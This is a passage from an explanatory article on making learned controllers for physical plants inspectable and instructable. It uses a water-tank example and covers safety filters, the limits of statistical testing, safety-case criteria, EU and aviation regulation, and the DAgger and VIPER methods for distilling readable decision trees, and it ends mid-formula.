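# Inspectable and Instructable Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Control

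## What it means to inspect and instruct a learned controller

A learned controller is a program that runs a physical system, such as a cooling plant, an engine or an aircraft. Engineers fit it to data or train it by trial and error instead of writing its rules by hand. It is often a neural network with thousands of numerical weights, and nobody can tell what it will do by reading them. Where a failure could injure people or wreck equipment, safety engineers want the controller to be inspectable, meaning they can find out what it will do before it does it. They also want it to be instructable, meaning they can set limits on it and correct it with predictable effects.

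### Feedback control and how a controller is learned

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. The plant's state, x, is a list of numbers that describe its present condition, such as temperatures, pressures, and speeds. The controller, π, takes in the state and returns a command, u = π(x), such as a valve position or a motor torque. Reinforcement learning researchers call π a policy. In the feedback loop, the command changes the state, sensors measure the new state, and the controller computes the next command from it.

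*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual form of the design problem, which is to choose π to minimise an objective J, such as energy use or distance from a target, subject to constraints g(x, u) ≤ 0. For example, setting g = p − 8 requires a pressure p to stay at or below 8. In practice, engineers may only partly know the objective, the constraints and the equations of the plant, and they use data to fill the gaps.

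A water tank is enough to show all of this. Let x be the water level. In every time step the outlet drains 2 units and the pump adds u, so

x_next = x + u − 2.

The pump rate u lies between 0 and 5, and the level x must not exceed 10. If the objective is to hold the level near 8, a good controller is u = 10 − x, cut off at the pump's limits. At level 6 it pumps 4, and the level rises to 8. At level 8 it pumps 2, which exactly replaces what drains away.

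In reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward instead of that formula. The reward is a number that scores each step, and a training program looks for the controller that collects the most of it, usually as a sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … in which a factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The program tries pump rates, some of them at random, records the resulting level and reward, and shifts the controller's parameters towards commands that led to higher rewards. The methods that do this without a model of the plant need little prior knowledge, but Schoellig and colleagues say that they need extremely large amounts of data and carry no safety guarantee. Bensalem and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, add the difficulty of translating safety requirements into the reward. For the tank, a reward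 that counts only the distance from 8 scores a level of 11, which is an overflow, the same as a harmless level of 5.

Imitation learning starts from an expert instead. Engineers record pairs of states and commands while the expert runs the plant, then fit a controller that reproduces the commands. The expert may be a human operator, or a program that chooses good commands but computes too slowly for everyday use. But a careful operator rarely lets the tank reach 9.5, so the records hold little about what to do there. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted roughly 40,000 small controllers to neural-network experts. Training a controller only on states the expert had visited worked less well than letting the controller run and asking the expert for the right command in each state the controller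 reached.

### Limits on the command and limits on the plant

The tank has two different kinds of limit. The pump's range is an action limit, which bounds the command itself, so one line of code that caps the command at 5 enforces it for any controller. The maximum level is a state limit, which bounds what happens in the plant, so enforcing it requires knowing how the plant responds.

| Level now | Next level if the pump runs at 5 | Highest pump rate that keeps the next level at or below 10 |
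|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 7 | 10 | 5 |
| 9 | 12 | 3 |
| 10 | 13 | 2 |

A pump rate of 5 is within the action limit in every row, but it floods the tank in the last two. To respect the state limit, the controller must keep u at or below 12 − x. This bound changes with the level, and an engineer can derive it only from the tank's equation.

From any level up to 10, the controller can shut the pump and the tank's level will fall. If the pump responded one step late, however, a tank at level 9 with a command of 5 already on its way would reach 12 whatever the controller did next, breaking the limit even though level 9 satisfies it. Schoellig and colleagues explain more generally that satisfying the constraints at one instant does not guarantee satisfying them afterwards. Safety therefore requires a control-invariant set, which is a set of states from which some permitted command always keeps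 the plant inside the set. For the late pump, each state in that set must include both the level and the command already on its way.

Limits also differ in strength. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels. A hard constraint holds at every step, a probabilistic constraint holds with at least a stated probability, and a soft constraint penalizes violations without ruling them out. According to the paper, limits on commands are typically hard, while limits on states may be soft. This fits the tank, where limits on commands need no model. Even a hard constraint is only as reliable as its assumptions, which in the tank include the drain rate of 2.

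### Reading, tracing and proving

A controller is a black box to engineers who know only its inputs and outputs. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, notes that some systems with nothing hidden are so complex that they might as well be black boxes too. Most neural networks fit that description, because engineers can examine every weight and still learn little about how the network works.

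Inspection comes in three grades. The most demanding for a human is to read the whole controller and know from it what it will do in any state. This is easy for the rule u = 10 − x. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, called a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Simulatability depends on size as well as form. Lipton argued that a deep decision tree, a long list of rules or a linear formula with very many terms may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, likewise ask that a controller be both explicit and compact enough to read.

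Tracing one decision is easier than understanding a whole controller. A decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no tests that ends in a command, and Ringer and Tokic began with trees of up to 1,024 endpoints. A balanced tree of that size contains 1,023 tests, too many for anyone to keep in mind, but a single decision passes through only ten. Kohler and colleagues measured the two kinds of effort separately, after rewriting each controller as a plain step-by-step program. They used the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading it all, and its running time per command as a proxy for the effort of working out one action. Both measures are convenient, but neither involved human readers.

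*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) gives an example of a traced decision in a controller that picks rules for ordering jobs. The paper writes one condition as a weighted sum. If the sum is above zero, the jobs with the most work remaining go first. The number of available operations has a weight of +1.20, and the variability of operation times has a weight of −1.84. Anyone can check why the controller dropped the rule on a given occasion by entering the figures from that occasion and seeing which term brought the sum below zero.

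The remaining grade is proof. Engineers write a specification, a precise statement of what the controller must or must not do, and show that it holds in every state it covers. The proof for the tank is that at any level x up to 10, the command is at most 10 − x, so the next level is at most x + (10 − x) − 2 = 8. No number of test runs could cover all those levels. A proof does not require a human to read the controller, since software can sometimes do the checking, but the controller's form affects how much computing time this takes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Barceló and colleagues that the time needed to compute answers to questions about how a model reaches its decisions stays manageable as decision trees grow, but not as multilayer networks do.

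Reading a controller does not prove that it works, even when the controller is tiny. Bosio and Mueller (2024), in *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, used a language model to propose controllers written as short Python programs. They present the controller that balances a pendulum both as code and as an equation, but the two differ in a sign. The code negates the angle before using it. The equation omits this step and, by the paper's own equation of motion, would push the pendulum away from upright.

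Engineers should install the same controller they inspect. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes controllers that are understandable in themselves from surrogates, which are readable models fitted to imitate an opaque controller that remains in use. A surrogate can be a poor guide to the controller it imitates. On a simulated running robot, Ringer and Tokic's tree scored about 5,000, while the network it imitated scored about 8,900, so an engineer who read the tree would have learned rather little about the network.

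### Limits, edits and corrections

Instruction takes three forms. Engineers can set a limit, as with the pump's cap or the bound u ≤ 12 − x. They can edit the controller directly. For example, replacing the 10 in u = 10 − x with a 9 makes the level settle at 7 instead of 8. Or they can correct its behaviour, by taking over or by demonstrating the right command, and then retrain it on the examples. An operator might shut the pump at level 9.5 several times until the controller does the same. The effect is clear at 9.5 but less clear at other levels, because in a neural network the weights that determine the command at 9.5 also help determine it at 5.

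Bosio and Mueller argue that interpretability in learning-based control should include both the ability to read a system's logic and "the capacity to modify it with a clear understanding of the consequences". They tried this on a controller that moves a cup to catch a ball on a string. In simulation, they noticed that the ball often struck the side of the cup, so they added two lines of code that lower the cup slightly when the ball is well above it. Over 10,000 simulated attempts with each version, the edited program missed far less often than the original.

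That is a real correction, and it needed no retraining. But the people who made it had designed the method, and even they knew only the direction of the effect from intuition and had to learn its size from the simulation. They say user studies could help show how well the approach works for other people. Ringer and Tokic rely less on predicting the effect of an edit. They simplify a tree piece by piece, rerun it after every cut, keep the cut only if the score stays above a threshold, and record each accepted step so that others can audit it. Their results suggest that this caution is warranted. On a simulated moon landing, one tree scored 90% of its teacher network's reward with 1,024 endpoints, 52% with 116 and 78% with 32. Scores varied widely between attempts, so some of this variation may be noise, but hardly anyone could have predicted it from reading the trees. For all but the simplest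 controllers, then, people need to measure the effects of an edit to know what they are.

### A pair of words without a settled definition

"Inspectable and instructable" is not an established technical term, and the closest term, "interpretability", is not much better defined. Lipton wrote in 2016 that interpretability had no formal technical meaning, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls it ill-defined. *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) proposed the first workshop on the subject, and its open questions included how interpretability differs from explainability and how to measure it without user studies.

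The research is spread over several fields. Work on interpretable learning produces controllers that people can read and sometimes edit. Verification researchers prove properties, often of networks that nobody reads. Safe learning, the subject of Brunke and colleagues' review, is mostly about how to respect limits during training and how to certify a finished controller against them. Standards bodies use the term "controllability" for nearly the same pair of ideas as inspection and instruction. ISO's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) covers whether an operator can observe a system's state and how control passes from one party to another. The New Lines Institute's policy brief *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* lists human interpretability and the ability to intervene in a system's internal mechanisms among the problems that keep machine learning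 out of safety-critical uses.

### Why each property needs the other

Suppose engineers trace an unfamiliar tank controller and find that at level 9 it pumps 4, which takes the level to 11. If they cannot instruct the controller, they can only switch it off or retrain it and hope the behavior changes. The finding belongs in the safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, but only as a reason against approval.

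Instruction without inspection also fails, because engineers set limits without knowing which ones matter. They might cap the pump at 4 as a precaution and believe the tank is safe, although the cap doesn't change the command at level 9. After each correction, they also couldn't tell what else had changed. Kohler and colleagues make a similar point in their paper on editable trees, where they say it is harder to detect that a black-box controller is pursuing the wrong goal, and harder to correct it.

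Engineers have much less need to read the controller when a separate safety filter checks each command and changes any that would lead to an unsafe state. The filter can hold the tank to u ≤ 12 − x without anyone knowing how the controller arrived at its command. Engineers still have to inspect the filter and the plant model it uses. If the outlet clogs and drains 1 unit per step instead of 2, a filter that still assumes 2 will let the level rise to 11.

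## Why testing alone cannot show that a controller is safe

Safety engineers try to find faults such as a clogged outlet on paper, before anyone fills the tank. They have an established method for this, and they resist neural networks largely because the networks fit it badly. A trained controller is easy to run and score, but testing cannot replace this method for a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours, because the tests would take hundreds of thousands of years.

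### From a hazard to a line of code

The method starts with hazard analysis, in which engineers try to list every hazard the system could create, along with its causes. A hazard is a situation that could harm people, property or the environment. Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, describe two techniques. In a functional failure analysis, engineers ask what happens if the system doesn't perform each of its functions, or performs it wrongly. In a hazard and operability study, they go through the design with a fixed list of guide words to find failures that nobody had considered. For the tank, "less" might lead them to consider an outlet that drains less than 2 units, and "late" might lead them to consider a pump that responds one step late.

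Engineers then rate the risk of each hazard by how likely and how severe the harm would be. No system is free of risk. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, therefore defines safety as risk below the level that society tolerates. That level depends on the use. For example, people might tolerate rainwater overflowing into a yard once a year, but not acid.

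Where the risk is too high, engineers design a safeguard and write it down as a requirement. For the tank, the requirement is that the level never exceeds 10. They refine this into a rule that a programmer can implement, such as limiting the commanded pump rate to 12 − x when the level is x. The programmer writes a line of code that takes the smaller of the desired pump rate and 12 − x. A record links the hazard to the requirement, the requirement to that line, and the line to its tests. The NASA researcher Goodloe explains in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that engineers in civil aviation have to demonstrate these links at every step of refinement. The links help engineers find requirements that were never implemented, as well as code that has no corresponding requirement and may do something nobody intended.

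Engineers then test the code against the requirements and measure coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests exercise. For the most critical flight software, the DO-178C guidelines call for tests that make every decision in the code take each possible outcome. If the tests never reach some branch, either a test is missing or the branch should not be there.

All of this goes into the safety case. For the tank, it might start with the claim that the tank is safe enough to run unattended. Narrower claims would support that one, for example that the list of hazards is complete, that the bound prevents an overflow, and that the code implements the bound. The evidence comes from both testing and analysis of the design, and Kurd and Kelly hold that a highly critical system needs both.

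### Where a neural network breaks the chain

Suppose a network with a few thousand weights has learned to run the tank and has kept to the bound 12 − x in every trial. The hazard and the requirement are the same as before, but the requirement can no longer be traced to any line of code. Kurd and Kelly write that ordinary networks scatter their function around the weights "in incomprehensible fashion". If the network respects the bound, all its weights together produce that result, along with everything else the network does. The reverse check also fails, because nobody can identify a weight that serves no requirement.

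Coverage measures for conventional software do not carry over to neural networks either. Goodloe describes the common equivalent for networks, choosing test inputs until every neuron has been active at least once. This is easy to achieve but is weak evidence of safety, because a network has hardly any branches to cover. It performs much the same multiplications and additions on every input, and its mistakes lie in the numerical values.

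How much this matters depends on the network's task. Goodloe distinguishes tasks that have an "actionable" specification, one precise enough to turn into a program or a check, from tasks that have none. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a hummingbird, so a bird classifier's only specification is its examples. The National Academies committee describes the training set as taking the place of a written specification for learned components in general. Such a specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input.

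Requirements are often easier to write for controllers than for classifiers. The tank's state is a single number and its limit is an inequality, so an engineer can write the requirement without knowing how the controller will meet it. The remaining difficulty is ensuring that the implementation meets the requirement. Engineers may be able to do this by training a controller that they can read, by proving that the network satisfies the inequality, or by enforcing the inequality in a separate filter. If the controller depends on a camera, however, the requirement itself becomes hard to write, as it is for classifiers.

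### Three billion hours

If engineers cannot analyse the controller, they can still run it and count failures. The usual reliability target for life-critical systems is a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion, for missions of one to ten hours. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli asked how long it would take to confirm such a figure by testing, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

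The calculation is short. Suppose failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of running for T hours without one is e^(−λT). Engineers who have seen no failures want to claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below λ. For that, a controller with a rate as bad as λ must have had at most a 5% chance of getting through the test:

e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, which gives T ≥ ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

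For a rate of one in a billion, T is 3 billion hours. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) applies this rule to the four safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. Level 4 is the strictest. The last row below adds the one-in-a-billion target, which goes beyond the standard. The last two columns convert the hours into calendar time.

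| Target | Failure rate per hour must be below | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time with one system | Time with 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| Level 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| Level 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| Level 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |
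| Life-critical target | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

Testing is feasible for some levels in this table. The maker of a thousand identical pump controllers could gather the required hours for level 1 in two weeks and for level 3 within four years. Where the worst possible failure is modest, operating experience could provide much of the evidence in the safety case, but it cannot do so for flight controls. Butler and Finelli's example is stricter still, with a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. They calculate that even with 10,000 systems on test, engineers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

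If the controller fails during the test, engineers will want to fix it. For a network, that usually means retraining, which produces a new controller that the hours already logged did not test. Butler and Finelli considered whether those hours could still count as evidence if the repairs showed a trend of improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 98% per input to under 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. Extending the trend, Butler and Finelli estimated that the program would need 23 repairs to reach their target, and that finding the last of those bugs would alone take about 340,000 years.

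Running several controllers and taking a vote does not solve the problem. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli report an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested this assumption of independence on 27 versions of one program with a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Without that assumption, engineers have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, and the rate they need to confirm is as small as the original target. For networks trained on the same data, gaps in that data are an obvious cause of joint failures.

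The same limit applies to conventional flight software, which nobody tests for 3 billion hours before its first flight. Authorities accept that software because developers combine testing with hazard analysis, tracing and review. Much of that analysis is impossible when the controller is a neural network that people cannot read, so the safety case has to depend more on testing than it did before.

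### What the number assumes

Three billion hours is enough only if several assumptions hold, and Ladkin shows how easily they fail. The failure rate must stay constant, regardless of what has happened before. A controller that keeps learning in service violates this assumption, as does a plant whose pump wears out. Someone must also notice every failure, including those that another fault masks.

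The inputs during the test must follow the same distribution as the inputs in later use. Ladkin gives the example of software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. That combination never appears in the operating records. If it occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will occasionally fail, even though the old and new inputs otherwise match. Learned controllers are especially vulnerable to this problem because their commands help determine which states they encounter next, so retraining a controller can change its inputs as well as its responses.

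Engineers must also rule out hidden influences. In another of Ladkin's examples, a developer assured the assessors that a piece of software did not depend on satellite positioning. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. No number of failure-free hours with a good GPS signal would have revealed the dependence.

### What simulation can and cannot add

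Simulation can run faster than real time. In Butler and Finelli's formula, the expected test time is RKt/P, where R is the time needed to test one input, K is the number of inputs per hour of service, t is the mission length, and P is the permitted failure probability. At real-time speed RK equals 1, and faster testing shortens the expected time in proportion. They found that a system with one input a day would take only 1.3 years to test at a tenth of a second per input. They set such cases aside because real-time controllers rarely work so slowly and the slower ones usually need more computing for each input.

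Cheap computing has weakened that objection. A small network can compute a command in well under a millisecond, and simulating the tank takes very little computation. Ten thousand copies of the simulation, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would log 3 billion hours in less than two weeks. For plants that are simple to simulate, the number of hours is no longer the obstacle.

Those hours limit the controller's failure rate only in the simulated plant. To apply the result to the real plant, engineers would have to know that the simulator includes every danger that occurs at least once in a billion hours, and they could not feasibly gather enough experience with the real plant to know that. For example, a simulated tank that always drains 2 units might never overflow, but this would not show whether the controller could handle a clogged outlet. The National Academies committee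 calls this mismatch sim-to-real shift. It recommends detailed simulations of a system and its surroundings, known as digital twins, along with physical test sites where engineers can check that the simulated components behave like the real ones.

Simulation is much better at finding failures than at ruling them out. Engineers can start the tank at 9.9 with a half-blocked outlet and a delayed pump, and try a thousand variations in an afternoon without endangering anyone. If the tank overflows in one of those runs, they can investigate the failure and usually confirm it on the real equipment under controlled conditions.

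### Kurd and Kelly's four criteria

In 2003, Kurd and Kelly set out what a safety case for a neural network would have to establish. The overall claim is that the network is acceptably safe for a specified function, and four goals support that claim.

One of Kurd and Kelly's safety criteria requires engineers to show that the network's outputs match the intended function, or at least a part of it whose hazards they have dealt with. Kurd and Kelly don't think varying the inputs and watching the outputs is enough to show this. They also want an analysis of the neurons and weights, so this criterion requires inspection more clearly than the others do.

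Predictable and repeatable behaviour requires that a response that was correct before the network learned something new is still correct afterwards. Engineers therefore have to instruct the network, by imposing limits from the hazard analysis on its learning, and then inspect it to confirm that the limits held. Kurd and Kelly raise the option of permitting learning during development and forbidding it in service. An ordinary network with fixed weights gives the same command every time it receives the same inputs, but that command may still surprise engineers.

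**Tolerance of faulty inputs.** The network must detect and suppress inputs outside the specified set, or remain in a safe state. This depends mostly on instruction, because engineers decide which inputs to reject and what should happen when one arrives. Kurd and Kelly treat this criterion as optional, depending on the application.

The controller's output must stay within safe bounds for every input. Engineers can impose a bound or attach a monitor without inspecting the network, so this requirement also calls for instruction.

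The tank shows a difficulty with the last criterion, which looks the easiest to meet. Kurd and Kelly define a hazardous output as one outside a specified set or target function. Because the tank's maximum level is a state limit, the permitted set of pump rates changes with the level. Engineers need a sound model of the plant to work out that set, and a sound sensor to measure the level. Tolerance of faulty inputs is also necessary, at least for this tank. If the sensor reads 4 when the true level is 9, the bound 12 − x permits a rate of 8, the monitor lets a command of 5 through, and the level rises to 12.

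The criteria are goals without thresholds or methods for meeting them, so a network cannot pass them as it would a test. Kurd and Kelly left the detailed supporting arguments to later work, which included a constrained network they designed.

### What the law requires

Technical standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them compulsory. The National Academies committee describes binding rules that differ by sector, with separate US regulators for workplace machinery, road vehicles and medical devices, and a similar division in the European Union. These rules apply to a machine whether or not it contains a neural network. The US aviation regulator usually gets involved early in development, and the road vehicle regulator nearer the end.

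The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies across sectors, and its Article 14 comes close to making inspection and instruction legal duties. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it, and stop it. High-risk systems include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The act mostly does not apply directly to aircraft, but future EU aviation rules must take its high-risk requirements into account.

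The act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in products that already had their own safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Anyone relying on Article 14 for a controller therefore has to check which date applies to it.

Article 14 does not require anyone to trace a requirement through a network's weights, so an operator with a clear display, good training and a stop button might satisfy much of it even if the controller remained a black box. The National Academies committee notes that many approaches to safety-critical systems instead expect engineers to demonstrate safety before deployment, without counting on a person to step in. How well people step in is a separate empirical question.

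### What the guidance asks for

Aviation has the most detailed guidance in preparation, but its main standard is unfinished. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis by the US-based standards body SAE International, examines why engineers cannot reliably use existing aviation standards for AI. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, formed a joint committee in 2019 to fill the gap. Their standard, to be published as both ARP6983 and ED-324, will cover the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August and September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). At that time, SAE International (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. After publication, it will remain guidance until an aviation authority recognises it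 as a way of complying with the law.

A 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives non-binding guidance for machine learning that assists a human or works alongside one. It covers models that stop learning before approval. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first formal proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation.

The main document for safety systems in general is ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024. It is a technical report, so it contains advice but no requirements. However, Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, points out that courts may still treat such a document as a guide to good professional practice. A successor that does contain requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still a draft when the National Academies committee described it.

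Ladkin's main criticism is that TR 5469 describes controllers incorrectly. The report divides an AI system into a model, which holds the learned knowledge, and an algorithm, which is ordinary software that queries the model. According to the report, engineers can often handle the algorithm with existing safety methods. Ladkin compares this with adaptive flight control, in which a neural network sends commands to the aircraft's control surfaces and may keep learning in flight. In that case the learned component is the controller, and a wrong command can directly cause harm. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address the safety of such controllers.

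The criticism is strongest for controllers that keep learning. If the weights no longer change, the division fits fairly well, with the weights as the model and the code that multiplies them as the algorithm. Part of Ladkin's case also depends on the difference between a prediction and a command, but TR 5469 gives prediction only as an example of an output. Still, calling the weights a model does not give engineers a way to show that the commands are safe.

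The National Academies report is not binding, but it gives the broadest assessment of the field as of the end of 2024. Its committee found that learned components fell short of safety-critical standards, and contrasted the 97% accuracy of the best image classifier on a standard benchmark with the 99.9999999% that safety engineers commonly expect. The comparison is loose, because accuracy in labelling photographs is not a failure rate per hour, and labelling photographs is a very different task from controlling a pump. The committee's practical advice, which does not depend on this comparison, is that engineers should assume the learned component will sometimes be wrong and design the rest of the system to catch its errors.

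The committee also wants manufacturers to demonstrate that a system is safe enough before it goes into wide use, rather than have investigators find its faults after an accident. To do this, manufacturers would need ways to trace an error to its cause and to verify a network's properties, both of which the committee lists among the research gaps.

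## Learning controllers that people can read

If engineers can read a learned controller, they can once again link each requirement to the part that meets it and trace an error to its cause. Researchers have therefore tried to learn controllers as formulas, trees and short programs. These are harder to train than networks because gradient descent, the usual training method, works by changing weights slightly in whichever direction improves the result. A slight change to a yes-or-no test usually has no effect, and lines of code can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

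Researchers can train a network as usual and then fit a readable controller to its behaviour, or they can use a training method that works directly on the readable form. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists 34 works that take the first approach and 54 that take the second, but 20 of the 54 split a task into subtasks, and eight of those 20 were designed without readability in mind. Decision trees are the most common readable form overall.

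### Formulas, rules, trees and programs

A linear rule multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight and adds up the results, as u = 10 − x does for the tank. A rule list is a series of conditions, each with a command, and the controller uses the first condition that holds. A list for the tank might be:

1. If the level is above 9, pump 0.
2. Otherwise, if the level is above 6, pump 2.
3. Otherwise, pump 5.

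A decision tree can express the same controller by first testing whether the level is above 6 and, if so, whether it is above 9. A program can combine formulas and tests, store intermediate results, and repeat steps.

If the outlet works and the level starts at 9 or lower, the level never passes 9 under these rules. Rule 1 matters only when something goes wrong, such as a clog that makes the outlet drain 1 unit per step instead of 2. The level can then climb past 9, and rule 1 shuts the pump before the tank overflows.

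The rules are less precise than the formula, though. They only keep the level between 6 and 9, while u = 10 − x brings it to 8. A tree with a fixed command at each endpoint can follow a slope only in steps. It needs five endpoints to match u = 10 − x to within 0.5 between levels 5 and 10, and fifty to match it to within 0.05. When the command depends on several measurements, the numbers of steps multiply, and the tree soon becomes too large to read.

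### Copying a network with DAgger

In the copying route, a readable controller (the student) learns to imitate the trained network (the teacher). The simplest method is to fit the student to records of the teacher's behavior, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls behavioral cloning. Like the careful tank operator's records, these contain little about the states that the student's mistakes lead to.

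*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a student errs with probability ε in the states its teacher visits, its expected number of mistakes over a run of T steps can be as high as T²ε. At each step the student has a chance ε of going astray, and once astray it may keep making mistakes for the rest of the run. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that allows 10 expected mistakes per run, compared with Tε = 0.1 if mistakes did not compound.

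Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Let the teacher run the plant, and record each state with the teacher's command.
2. Fit a student to the records.
3. Let the student run the plant, and record the states it reaches.
4. Look up the teacher's command for each of those states, and add the new pairs to the old ones.
5. Fit a new student to everything collected so far, and go back to step 3.

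The records now include the states that the student's own mistakes lead to, along with the commands that would recover from them. After several rounds, engineers keep the student that performs best. When the teacher is a network, step 4 is easy because a computer can query it millions of times.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, with a human driver as the teacher and a linear rule as the student. When trained by behavioral cloning, the student kept falling off the track no matter how many laps the driver recorded, because the laps were all alike and none included a recovery. With DAgger, the student almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. In a second game, the character controlled by the cloned student often got stuck against obstacles. The teacher always jumped well before an obstacle, so its records contained no examples of what to do right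 next to one.

Ross and colleagues also proved that DAgger's mistakes grow in proportion to T when the teacher can recover from them quickly. The proof assumes that some student of the chosen form can imitate the teacher well in all the collected states, and that the measure of error is convex (bowl-shaped). The second assumption fails for decision trees, so DAgger loses this guarantee on them, though it still works in practice.

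### VIPER and the states where mistakes are costly

DAgger counts every disagreement with the teacher equally. A small tree cannot agree with a large network everywhere, so it matters which disagreements remain. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) proposed VIPER, a version of DAgger that gives more weight to states where a wrong command would have worse consequences.

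Many teachers come with an estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after giving command a in state s and following the teacher from then on. V(s) is the same total when the first command is the teacher's own. VIPER gives each state the weight

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where the minimum is over all possible commands. The weight is therefore the most that a single wrong command could cost.

If a state's two possible commands are worth 10 and 9.8, its weight is 10 − 9.8 = 0.2. If a second state's two commands are worth 10 and −50, its weight is 10 − (−50) = 60. Before fitting each tree, VIPER draws a new sample from the records in proportion to these weights, so it draws the second state 300 times as often as the first.

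This changes which states a small tree uses its tests for. Suppose the records contain 1,000 states like the first and 10 like the second, and the tree has room for one more test, which could correct either group. If every state counted equally, the test would go to the 1,000 states. With the weights, those states total 200 and the 10 dangerous states total 600, so the test goes to the dangerous states. The tree will then give the slightly worse command in many states where it hardly matters.

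The weight is a rough guide when there are more than two commands. If a third command in the second state were worth 9.9, the weight would still be 60, even if the tree only confused the two good commands. For networks that provide no Q values, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to each command. This measures how strongly the network prefers a command and may be a poor measure of danger.

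They compared the two methods on the video game Pong, where a perfect score is 21. The table gives the number of nodes, counting both tests and endpoints, in the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

VIPER's trees are far smaller, but the one that plays Pong perfectly still contains 384 tests. Some of those tests may be unnecessary, because *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that there are better trees of the same size as VIPER's.

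The size of the tree needed depends mostly on the task. Bastani and colleagues needed only one test and two commands to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, they needed 9,757 nodes to score 4,014, compared with the teacher's 4,189. That tree is a good copy of the teacher, and software might be able to analyse it, but it is too large for a person to read.

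### A rare state where the copy loses

A small tree can get a perfect score and still be a faulty copy of its teacher. Bastani and colleagues built a simplified Pong in which a paddle has to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. A tree with 31 nodes got the maximum score, averaged over 50 games, as did its teacher. The researchers then used a solver, a program that searches for any case in which a stated property fails, and found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it.

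The teacher network did not lose from that position, so the copying had introduced the fault. VIPER had lowered the risk of such errors by giving more weight to states where a wrong action does more harm, but it can only weight states that appear in its records. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding one test at the top, and the solver then found no further losing cases. They could not check the network in the same way, so they could not say whether it had losing positions of its own.

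Copying also ties the student to whatever solution the network learned. According to *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), a tree performs badly when trees in general are a poor fit for its teacher. This can happen even if the task has a simple solution, because the network's training did not favour solutions that a small tree can express.

### Training the tree itself

In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) train a tree by gradient descent without a teacher. They call it an interpretable continuous control tree, where "continuous" means that the command can take any value in a range, as a steering angle can.

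Earlier researchers had made trees trainable by softening the tests. A soft test computes

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(w·x − b))),

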